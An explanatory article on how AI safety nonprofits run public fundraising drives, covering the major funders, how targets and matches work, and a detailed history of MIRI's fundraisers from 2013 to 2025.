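# Public fundraising drives by AI safety nonprofits

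## Why AI safety nonprofits ask the public for money

AI safety nonprofits work to reduce the risk of serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some do technical research, while others work on policy, train newcomers or explain the subject to a general audience. A handful of foundations and very rich people fund most of this work. Some of these groups also hold public fundraising drives, which are open appeals for money from individuals, with a stated target or a closing date. A drive differs from a grant application mainly in its audience. Anyone can read the appeal and give twenty dollars, while a grant application goes privately to an institutional funder (a foundation or grantmaking body with staff or a formal process).

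### Who normally pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of the money it recommends comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The figures in the table below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list that the donation platform Manifund keeps. Many of the figures are best guesses from public information.

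| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Who can give through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Donors of more than $250,000 a year |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donors of more than $100,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | No public route |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Does not seek donations |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No formal route |
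| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Does not take donations |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Anyone |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now the Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Anyone |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the total in the 2025 column. That share is rough because some money passes from one funder to another and is counted twice. Only the two funders at the bottom take gifts of any size, so someone with $500 to give has few options beyond the nonprofits' own donation pages.

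Some of the funders also rely on the same few donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses outside evaluators to recommend grants, and its main funder has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and, by Manifund's count, is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the main round recommended. Both men are also backing Lightcone Commons, a grantmaking platform that opened in 2026 and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round.

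Pooled funds used to give small donors another way to support AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, took donations from anyone and made small grants, typically of $10,000 to $150,000. Its managers closed it in August 2026. One of them wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that few other funders were making AI safety grants when it began, and that several had since set up programmes making large numbers of grants. EA Funds, the LTFF's parent, opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place. Longview is also closing its pooled fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, discusses both closures in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It does not think its old evaluation of the LTFF can substitute for an evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund, since the team and scope are different.

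The AI companies themselves may bring a much larger change. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. His projection covers every cause, not just AI safety, and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. The team behind the new pooled fund is also betting that a lot of philanthropic money is about to arrive, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

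### Why a group turns to individuals

Many AI safety nonprofits raise large sums from institutions. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the main supporters. Small gifts would make little difference to a budget of that size.

Other groups fall outside what the main funder will support. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that they sometimes find outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, such as some conservative policy groups. They described themselves and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and said that other funders could correct their blind spots. They admitted, for example,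 that they had been slow to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable.

Even a group that Good Ventures supports may want money from other donors. Coefficient Giving reported that many of the top grantees want less than half of their income to come from any single source. For such a group, an outside dollar can be worth about two, because it lets the group accept roughly one more from Good Ventures without exceeding that limit. Policy groups may also want other donors because who funds them affects who will listen to them. A group working on European policy, for example, benefits from having visibly European funders.

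That article was written for people who could give at least $250,000 a year, and it makes a weaker case for small donors than for new large ones. A thousand gifts of $100 reduce a group's dependence on Good Ventures as much as one gift of $100,000, but they take far more work to collect. Small gifts can, however, provide a kind of independence that a grant from another foundation might not. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, tells prospective donors that their support helps it operate independently.

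Some groups receive less from a grant round than the evaluators thought they could use. After its 2025 round, which was expected to distribute about $35 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a second list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding, so that other donors could fund them. Grassroots groups, which organise ordinary citizens to press for limits on AI, say their shortage is more general. In the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) called them very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one such group, and most of the summaries came from the groups themselves, so the roundup is best read as an appeal rather than a survey.

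### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund was another very large funder for most of 2022. It funded work on AI, pandemics and other long-term risks with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the fund planned at its launch in February to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. Some of that went to causes other than AI safety, including $10 million to a vaccine company. By comparison, SFF's total for all of 2023 was $33 million.

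FTX collapsed that November. The Future Fund's leaders resigned together on 11 November and said they expected the fund to be unable to honour many of its grants. Because grants are often paid in instalments, the losses continued well beyond 2022. The news organisation ProPublica, for example, had received the first part of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, then learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. An AI safety group that had hired staff on the strength of a similar promise now had a budget shortfall and had to compete with others in the same position for support from the remaining funders. The LTFF made its 2023 public appeal in the aftermath of the collapse.

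### Three kinds of drive, and how a group sets its target

Yearly appeals run every December, more or less regardless of a group's finances. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, ran them for much of the 2010s. Groups make emergency appeals when a large funder leaves or gives less, and ask the public to replace the money before they have to lay people off or close. Groups that have already covered their core budget make expansion appeals to hire or start something new.

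These fundraising drives all follow the same arithmetic. For example, a hypothetical research group spends $100,000 a month and has a $300,000 reserve in case its income fails. The reserve covers three months, and the group would like to double it to cover six.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Planned spending next year | $1,200,000 |
| Minus expected income (a $700,000 grant and $100,000 from monthly donors) | −$800,000 |
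| Plus the addition it wants to its reserve | +$300,000 |
| Target | $700,000 |

The $700,000 is also the group's funding gap, the difference between what it says it could use well and what it expects to receive. A group may set its public target below the gap if it doubts it can raise the whole sum.

Runway is how long a group can operate on the money it already has. This group's runway is three months if no income arrives. If the expected income does arrive, the group loses only about $33,000 a month and its savings last nine months. A group can honestly quote either figure in an appeal, but donors learn little from it unless they know whether it counts expected income.

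If the grant falls through, the target doubles to $1.4 million. Even if the group gives up on the larger reserve, it needs $1.1 million to keep its present staff for the year, so the drive becomes an emergency appeal. If the grant were instead $1.1 million, it would cover the year's spending, and an appeal for another $150,000 might pay for one more researcher.

Donors often ask about marginal funding, meaning what the next dollars given would pay for. In the table, the first $400,000 keeps people employed and the next $300,000 goes into the bank. A donor who gives on the first day of the drive cannot know which of these the gift will pay for, because that depends on how much others give. It also depends on the group's guess about its income. A cautious group that counts only signed grants will publish a bigger target than one that also counts likely renewals, even if both need the same amount.

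A clear example comes from outside AI safety. On 1 December 2026, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprinted a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a small group that works on American shipping law. Balsa asked for $250,000 to continue mostly as it was and add a part-time editor, or $650,000 to grow as fast as it thought realistic. It estimated that a national security analyst would cost about $150,000, an economic analyst the same, and someone to draft legislation $80,000. These three posts account for about $380,000 of the $400,000 difference between the two targets.

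The letter also shows how a successful appeal for money to expand can leave a group needing to raise more each year afterwards. Balsa used to be able to stay open on about $100,000 a year. In 2025 it received $280,000 and used the money to hire a full-time analyst, and its lower target is now two and a half times the old budget.

### How a drive runs

Most drives begin with a long public post on the group's own site or on a forum such as LessWrong or the EA Forum, where many likely donors already read. The post usually covers what the group did over the past year, what it wants to do next and how much money it needs. Gates's roundup takes about fourteen minutes to read. A progress bar beside the appeal often shows how much has been raised.

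AI safety nonprofits collect public donations in several ways. Every.org processes one-off and recurring gifts to registered charities, which can also set up a fundraising page with a running total. On Manifund, projects post public proposals that donors can fund directly, which suits individuals and very new groups. Patreon handles monthly payments and mostly serves people who make videos, podcasts or writing. Some groups use none of these platforms. Transluce, for example, asks donors to send an email.

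Drives often open on Giving Tuesday, the Tuesday after Thanksgiving. They usually end on 31 December, because American donors must give by then to deduct the gift from that year's taxable income. The weeks from November to the end of the year are known as giving season.

Many drives also have a match, a promise by one donor to give a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a cap. People disagree about whether matches bring in new money or only relabel money that was coming anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) regularly offers matches, and its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains the rules with an imaginary Beta Institute. The institute asks for its first $35,000 as an ordinary grant, and for a match of two dollars for each dollar of outside gifts, on up to $50,000 of those gifts. If SFF's process recommends $100,000 in total, the institute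 gets $35,000 outright and up to $65,000 as a match, and it must raise $32,500 from other people to collect the full match. If it raises less, it can still claim part of the match, as long as the matching money comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter.

An institutional funder can be the reason a public drive happens. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives extra weight in its formula to applicants who accept a matching pledge, because it believes a matched dollar draws in others. Applicants choose their own deadline for the match from four dates, the earliest being 31 December. SFF says an early date gives donors more urgency and a late one gives the group more time. The sums can be large. SFF's 2026 list shows a plain grant of $775,000 to METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and a matching pledge of another $1,426,000.

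### Where the figures come from

The organisations' own posts are the best source for targets and often the only source for the number of donors, but they are also advertising. A group that misses its target has little reason to publish a final total, and any total it does publish may combine gifts received with pledges and matching money. Matched totals are also a poor guide to public support. Under the Survival and Flourishing Fund rules, gifts from foundations and companies count towards the match, as do gifts that donors had promised before the match existed.

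Platform counters are more precise but cover only what passes through the platform. They may miss a cheque, bank transfer or gift of shares sent straight to the charity. The gap can be large. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's account on Manifund shows $1.75 million of grants in 2025, while Manifund estimates that the fund gave $15 million that year through all channels.

American charities report their total income and spending each year on a standard tax return, Form 990. The returns become available late, so when Kahn looked up the American arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism in November 2022, the latest figures were for the end of 2020. They included $1.6 million in cryptocurrency but not who had given it. The form also adds grants and small donations together, so readers can't use it to work out how much a particular drive raised. Many small groups have no filing of their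 own because they receive their money through a larger charity. For example, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund list, grants for AI Safety Camp go to a charity called Ashgro, and grants for the research group AI Impacts go to MIRI.

Funders' grant databases help track institutional funding, but they are also incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and another of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical safety group. Published totals also change. For example, SFF cut the recommended sum for its 2026 main round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it.

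## MIRI's yearly fundraisers, 2013 to 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of the 2010s its staff worked on mathematical problems that they thought had to be solved before anyone could safely build an AI smarter than people. It was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, when it took its present name and switched from building a movement to doing research. Until 2012 it also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, which earned money from ticket sales. After selling the conference, it depended on donations.

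Almost all of those donations came from individuals. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), by its then director Luke Muehlhauser, lists the income from March 2013 through February 2014. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency developer, gave $525,000 in the currency XRP. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000, and other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. MIRI received no grants. It had begun applying for them only in late 2013, and there were few places to apply. The Long-Term Future Fund did not open until 2017. Muehlhauser's successor, Nate Soares (2015), described a 2015 grants programme, with $10 million from Elon Musk and $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy, as an attempt to jump-start the field.

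MIRI's appeals were public, but its donors came from a small set of communities. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across MIRI. Of the roughly 35 who replied, 21 had found it through blog posts by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and four more through his Harry Potter fan fiction. Muehlhauser wrote that it was very difficult to find donors who had not already spent time in those communities. He planned to steer new contacts towards them rather than ask for money straight away.

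### The drives year by year

The table uses MIRI's own announcements and closing posts. The sums raised include matching money.

| Drive | Target | Raised | Donors | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $200,000, to be doubled | $400,000 | "Dozens" | $200,000 from Tallinn, Loren Merritt, Rick Schwall and Alexei Andreev |
| Winter 2013 | Enough to claim the full match | Full match claimed | — | $250,000 from Thiel |
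| Summer 2014 | $200,000, to be doubled | Over $400,000 | 116 | $200,000 from Tallinn, Schwall and Edwin Evans |
| Winter 2014 | $100,000, to be doubled | Over $200,000 | 83 | $100,000 from Thiel |
| Summer 2015 | Five steps, $250,000 to $6M | $631,957 | 263 | None |
| Winter 2015 | Four steps, $150,000 to $6M | $351,298 | 175 | Up to $50,000 from a poker player, Ferruell |
| Autumn 2016 | $750,000, $1M, $1.25M | $589,248 | 251 | Employers only |
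| December 2017 | $625,000, $850,000, $1.25M | $2,504,625 | 358 | $300,000 from poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley |
| Late 2018 | $500,000, $1.2M | $951,817 | 348 | $229,000 through Smith's Double Up Drive, plus smaller matches |
| December 2019 | $1M | $601,120 | At least 259 | $45,915 from Facebook, plus employers |
| 2020 | No drive | — | — | — |

Some of these figures changed after the drives ended, but not by enough to matter here. A MIRI newsletter (2018) lists 341 donors for the 2017 drive instead of 358. Future of Life Institute's *Why MIRI matters and other MIRI news* (2016) lists 176 donors and $351,411 for winter 2015.

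### Matching drives

MIRI's early drives all relied on matches. The one that closed in January 2013 had a goal of $115,000 and brought in $230,000 with the match, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013). That summer, four donors offered to double gifts up to a total of $200,000, according to MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge* (2013). MIRI's *2013 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2013) reports that the drive was still $555 short at 8:45 on the last evening, and that a donor gave exactly $555 eight minutes later.

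Thiel's match the following winter was more complicated. He matched most donors' gifts one to one, but gave three dollars for each dollar from a "new large donor", meaning someone whose past gifts came to less than $5,000 and who now gave or pledged at least that much. MIRI pointed out that employers' contributions counted towards the $5,000. A donor could therefore give $2,500, have an employer add $2,500, and bring in $15,000 from Thiel, for a total of $20,000. One donor who had given $5,000 wrote of "netting a cool $20,000 for MIRI" in the comments on *MIRI's Winter 2013 Matching Challenge* (2013).

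Ten new large donors came forward, and the drive finished three weeks early. *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) attributes the speed to the triple match. The match also meant that Thiel supplied most of the money. If each of the ten gave the $5,000 minimum, they drew $150,000 from him, and everyone else had to give only $100,000 to claim the rest. Donors other than Thiel would then have given $150,000 in total, or less if any of the ten gave more than $5,000.

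In summer 2014 MIRI ran another simple match, of $200,000 (MIRI, *2014 Summer Matching Challenge*, 2014), and later reported it complete (MIRI, *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!*, 2014). For the winter drive, Thiel pledged $150,000 unconditionally and another $100,000 only if other donors matched it (MIRI, *2014 Winter Matching Challenge*, 2014). Readers could see that their gifts affected at most $100,000 of his $250,000, which is more than most matches disclose. More than 75 people had completed the match by 18 December, over three weeks before the deadline (MIRI, *2014 Winter Matching Challenge Completed!*, 2014).

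MIRI dropped donation matching in its summer 2015 fundraiser. Soares explained that the large donors who would normally have provided matching funds were giving to the drive directly. If they were willing to do that, some of the earlier matching money would probably have gone to MIRI even without a match.

### Stepped targets in 2015

MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) explains that the new design was meant to describe what MIRI could do at several levels of funding and let donors "decide how quickly we can grow". MIRI had three researchers at the time, with two more due to start that summer. Soares set out five steps.

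| Target | What MIRI said the money would buy |
|---|---|
| $250,000 | Existing work, a 12-month runway and one to three researchers on top of those five |
| $500,000 | A team of ten core researchers within the year, and one or two specialists in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science |
| $1.5M | A full-scale search for top mathematicians around the world, with better job offers |
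| $3M | Better equipment and operations, specialised conferences, programming tournaments and the start of a longer runway |
| $6M | A second research team, working in parallel on a different approach |

MIRI gave a number of researchers for only the two lowest targets. Above $500,000 its promises became vaguer, and donors would have found it hard to check later whether MIRI had kept them. Still, the list gave donors a much better idea of what additional money would do than a single target would have. One reader commented on the EA Forum that it made the effect of a possible donation clearer.

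The drive raised $631,957, passing the $500,000 step but stopping far short of the next one at $1.5 million. It was MIRI's best total to date by more than $200,000. The total on the last morning was $543,373, according to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), so nearly $89,000 arrived at the very end. MIRI (2015) credited mid-sized donors, since many more people than before had given between $5,000 and $50,000. The list gave donors little idea of what money raised between the two steps would do, and the last $132,000 or so fell in that range.

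MIRI sped up its hiring, as *2015 in review* (2016) describes. It entered 2016 with six full-time researchers and had seven research staff by September, plus some contractors. That was up from three when the summer 2015 drive opened, but short of the ten described in the $500,000 target.

The growth also raised the amount MIRI needed every year. It had averaged about $1 million a year in income over the previous five years. In *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), MIRI calculated that it would need close to $2 million a year by mid-2017 to keep to its plans. In its winter 2015 drive, it had asked for $150,000 to hold steady or $450,000 to keep growing at the same rate, and it raised an amount between the two.

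### Open Philanthropy and the small donor

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, about three times what MIRI received in grants in 2015. The grant came with a critical review of MIRI's research. MIRI opened its yearly drive soon afterwards, on 16 September, with a basic target of $750,000. In the appeal, MIRI told readers that the grant was not a full endorsement and that a few regular donors were giving less than usual that year.

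With four days left, the drive had raised about $384,000. Soares estimated that this was 35% to 60% of what he would have expected based on past drives. He worried that donors thought Open Philanthropy would now take care of MIRI, or that they had read its behaviour as a signal to scale back. Open Philanthropy had expected its grant to raise MIRI's income for the year from $1.6–2 million to $2.1–2.5 million, and had made the grant partly to see what MIRI would do with the extra $500,000. That extra money would disappear if other donors gave $500,000 less because of the grant, a problem grantmakers call fungibility.

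Gregory Lewis, a forum member who had criticised MIRI's output for years, had another explanation. He thought previously enthusiastic donors had cooled because Open Philanthropy, a respected funder, had examined the research in depth and come away unimpressed. He also thought the review was about as fair as MIRI could have hoped for. Open Philanthropy had consulted outside academics and two people who had worked with MIRI before, one of whom, Daniel Dewey, had spent more than 100 hours trying to understand the work. When Soares attributed much of the disagreement to the difficulty of explaining the research, Lewis replied that this made MIRI sound "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He did not think the evidence justified spending $2 million a year, let alone raising another million.

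Soares accepted blame for explaining the research badly to Dewey and said it was reasonable for cautious donors to wait for clearer results. In defense of the papers, he said MIRI had picked them because they mattered to its thinking, not because the proofs were difficult. He had also warned Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8% chance of outside reviewers calling one of them good. Lewis was surprised that MIRI had not sent its most academically impressive work. Soares answered that it had submitted one such paper, but Open Philanthropy left it out of the review because it did not meet other criteria.

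Lewis also suggested that donors might be waiting to see whether others would fill the gap first. The final figures fit this explanation quite well. The drive ended at $589,248, including pledges to give later in the year. That was about $205,000 more than the total with four days to go, and by 22 December further donations had covered the remaining $160,000.

Two Open Philanthropy staff members, including Dewey, then named MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors that winter. Lewis had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than the last. He lost, and the winner sent the money to MIRI.

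### The 2017 cryptocurrency surge

Open Philanthropy's next grant was for $1.25 million a year over three years. MIRI (2017) set that year's fundraising targets in addition to this money. It planned to spend $3.5 million in 2019 and expected to begin that year with about nine months of runway, or $2.6 million. It wanted 18 months, so it needed about $2.6 million more. It assumed that the 2017 drive, the 2018 drive and donations in between would each raise a third of this, or about $875,000, which is close to the 2017 drive's middle target of $850,000.

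The 18-month target was new, since MIRI had aimed for 12 months in earlier drives. MIRI said it was more comfortable than before and told long-time supporters that this might be a better year than usual to consider other projects, though it did not know of any it thought would make better use of an additional dollar.

Donors gave $2,504,625, twice the top target. Five people gave 57% of it, according to the figures in MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave $763,970 near the end of the month, the bitcoin investor Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and the three poker players paid their full $300,000 match. Another 42 donors gave between $5,000 and $50,000 each, for a total of $631,595, and 75 gave between $500 and $5,000 each, for a total of $113,556. Around 235 donors gave less than $500 each. Even if each had given $500, their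 gifts would have made up under 5% of the money.

Cryptocurrency, including the poker players' match, accounted for 66% of the total. The drive would still have cleared its top target of $1.25 million without Buterin's donation, but would have raised about $850,000 without any cryptocurrency. MIRI had left large surprise gifts out of its targets because it thought it unwise to count on them, and the results of the following years supported that judgment.

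MIRI forecast a 2018 budget of $2.8 million but spent about $3.5 million, with much of the difference going to a broader search for recruits. It aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. Its research staff had grown by two after one year and by eight after two, with a ninth person about to start.

### Smaller drives and private research

For 2018, MIRI (2018) used a simpler rule of raising enough each year to pay for the next. It expected to spend $4.8 million in 2019, or $5.5 million at the high end, and had already raised $4.3 million by late November, before the drive got going. Its two targets, $500,000 and $1.2 million, were the amounts it still needed to cover those two budgets.

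MIRI's 2018 fundraiser raised $951,817, about 37% of it from matches, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The largest match was the Double Up Drive, at $229,000. The most unusual was from WeTrust, a cryptocurrency platform, which divided a pool among 18 nonprofits using a formula that gave heavy weight to the number of donors as well as the amounts they gave. MIRI had 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the runner-up, and received over 91% of the pool. The formula favored a small but keen following more than an ordinary match would, although the whole WeTrust campaign brought MIRI only a little over $31,000.

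Cryptocurrency fell to about 6% of the 2018 total. The rest came to roughly $895,000, slightly more than the $850,000 in 2017. But the 2018 figure includes the poker players' match, while the 2017 figure excludes it because that year's match was in cryptocurrency. Without the match, the 2018 figure is about $665,000. Ordinary giving may therefore have fallen, but most of the $1.55 million drop between the two drives was in cryptocurrency.

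MIRI acknowledged in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had increasingly kept its research results to itself since early 2017, and in late 2018 it announced a general policy of not disclosing research by default. Donors who had once been able to read the papers, or at least other people's opinions of them, now had to trust the staff. They did not immediately abandon MIRI, and the 2018 drive, which opened within days of the announcement, comfortably passed its lower target.

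The complaints appeared in the results of the next drive. MIRI (2019) asked for $1 million towards a 2020 budget of about $6.8 million. It tried to make up for the secrecy by highlighting its published work and quoting Soares on the private work. Soares was candid for a fundraising appeal, saying that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but that he still felt the team was on a productive track.

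The drive raised $601,120, including matching money, according to MIRI's *February 2020 newsletter* (2020). In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, Colm Ó Riain, who ran MIRI's fundraising, wrote that several donors had objected to the private-research policy. Some disagreed with it, while others felt they no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other places to give. He listed this among eight possible reasons for the shortfall and did not claim to know how much each had mattered.

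Some of his other reasons seem weaker as explanations for the fall from 2018 to 2019. Low cryptocurrency prices help explain why the 2019 drive raised so much less than the 2017 one, but cryptocurrency donations had already almost vanished by the 2018 drive. The change in American tax law applied in both 2018 and 2019. The loss of matches is a more plausible cause. MIRI had three counterfactual matches in 2018 (ones whose money it would not otherwise have received) and only one in 2019, a Facebook match on Giving Tuesday. The missing Double Up Drive money alone equals about two-thirds of the $351,000 fall.

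Chance also played a part. Ó Riain noted that between one and four large donors, many of them one-time or occasional, strongly affected the size of each drive. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. The number of donors also fell, from 348 to at least 259, but that drop is hard to interpret because MIRI counted all its anonymous donors as one person and had far more of them than before. The policy clearly cost MIRI some gifts, but the figures don't show whether the loss was $20,000 or $200,000.

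The $400,000 shortfall did little damage because MIRI relied much less on its drives by 2019. The two drives in 2015 together raised the equivalent of about 60% of the year's budget, while the 2019 drive raised about 10%. The shortfall equalled roughly three weeks of planned spending for 2020, and MIRI still began that year with reserves for 1.2 to 1.4 years. A donor giving $500 in 2015 could reasonably hope to help pay for a hire, but the same gift made less difference by 2019 because MIRI had those reserves and a large institutional funder.

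MIRI did not hold a fundraiser in December 2020. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Open Philanthropy provided more than two-thirds of that income. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* puts Open Philanthropy's whole grant at around $7.7 million, so some of it was presumably for later years.

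MIRI also had less work to raise money for. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Donors who held back in 2019 because they could not judge the work did not know this, and MIRI's leaders had not yet concluded it, but those donors avoided funding a programme that the leaders gave up on within about a year. MIRI said it would wait to make its case to donors until its plans were more solid. Its next fundraiser was in 2025, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

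## MIRI's years without a fundraiser and its return in 2025

MIRI skipped its 2020 fundraiser because its plans were unsettled, then held none for the next few years because it had plenty of money. In May 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave it 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry votes in MakerDAO, an Ethereum project. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829, making the gift its largest ever. The same person had given $1.01 million in 2017, for a total of at least $16.6 million. That is more than the $15.9 million listed for Open Philanthropy in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026. Also in May 2021, Vitalik Buterin made a surprise gift of 1,050 ETH, Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159.

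The MKR donor allowed MIRI to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 through 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025, so the gift worked much like a five-year grant. The allowance covered between 36% and 47% of MIRI's spending in each of the first four years.

### Living on savings

The table uses MIRI's tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Net assets are what MIRI owns minus what it owes.

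| Year | Gifts and grants | Total income | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5M | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
| 2020 | $7.6M | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.8M | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.6M | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.2M | $1.9M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $0.6M | $1.5M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

The two cryptocurrency gifts made up more than three-quarters of what donors gave in 2021. From 2022 through 2024, MIRI took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million, and its net assets fell by almost half.

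In 2024 MIRI earned more from dividends and interest ($619,340) than from gifts and grants ($595,907). MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), the audited accounts for 2024, show that $310,000 of the grants came with restrictions on their use, most likely because the donors meant them for AI Impacts, whose grants pass through MIRI. The other $286,000 would have covered a little over two weeks of MIRI's spending.

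MIRI was hardly asking for money in these years, though. It spent $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, nearly all of it on staff time, down from $158,442 in 2023. Its low income is therefore weak evidence about how donors would have responded to an appeal.

MIRI kept most of its savings in shares, so its runway also depended on the stock market. In 2022 its net assets fell by $5.9 million, even though it spent only $3.4 million more than it took in. The remaining $2.4 million or so was probably a drop in the value of its investments, which MIRI would not report as a loss on its tax form until it sold them.

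### The cancelled drive of 2024

MIRI had planned to return to public fundraising in 2024. It generally tries to keep at least two years of reserves and had expected to fall below that level during the year, but it spent less than planned and its investments did well. Near the end of the year, MIRI projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and published a short update instead of holding a drive. It told readers that it did not urgently need money, but that donations would help it learn whether people wanted to fund its new strategy.

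These projections were a little optimistic. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 but reported $6.5 million in its tax filing, and it ended the year with about $15 million in financial assets. That was still enough for two years at the $6.5 million to $7 million it expected to spend in 2025.

One reader complained that the update had barely any detail about what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups working on AI risk. A member of MIRI's communications team agreed that the update lacked detail. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, moving to a larger office and preparing projects it had not yet announced. The staff member thought donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal the following year.

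### From research to public warning

By then MIRI was raising money for a different kind of work. It began scaling back its technical research in late 2020 and moving into communications and policy in 2023. Its leaders had concluded that research on making AI safe, at MIRI and elsewhere, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. They now thought human extinction was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend work on the most advanced AI. MIRI (2024) told supporters that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. One reader admired the humility of the decision. Readers also asked how confident MIRI could be that a research group would make a difference in policy.

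MIRI's spending changed accordingly between 2023 and 2024. Its outreach costs rose from $0.9 million to $1.8 million, while its research costs fell from $5.1 million to $3.2 million. Much of the remaining research was also new. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) describes the research programme as technical work in support of AI governance, such as a paper on how countries could verify that others were keeping to an agreement on AI. The form still contains an older statement of purpose, which includes building, if necessary, a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane goals.

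In 2015, donors to MIRI paid for mathematicians, whose papers anyone with the right training could judge. Donations in 2025 funded MIRI's efforts to persuade politicians and the public. This work was easier for a newcomer to understand, but its results were harder to measure because many other people were trying to influence the same debate.

### The December 2025 appeal

MIRI's main achievement that year was a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported in its appeal that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views, and that several members of Congress had said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI said it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. The book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had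 earned, so its sales did not reduce the need for donations.

MIRI asked for $6 million. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserves and to spend about $8 million in 2026. Two years at that rate would cost $16 million, $6 million more than its reserves. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had offered to match gifts made by the end of the year dollar for dollar, up to $1.6 million, so MIRI needed $4.4 million from other donors.

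The whole $6 million was for reserves. MIRI could have paid for 15 months of planned work without raising any money, so how much it needed to raise depended on how long it wanted its reserves to last. It would have needed only $2 million to meet its 2017 goal of 18 months, and would have had $2 million more than it needed for the 12-month goal of its earlier drives.

MIRI argued that the larger reserve would let it hire more confidently and start longer projects, because it would know it could pay for them. Its income was also much less reliable than in 2017, when it had a three-year grant from Open Philanthropy. It had received less than $600,000 in gifts and grants in 2024, so it could not safely assume that donors would cover an $8 million budget when its savings ran out.

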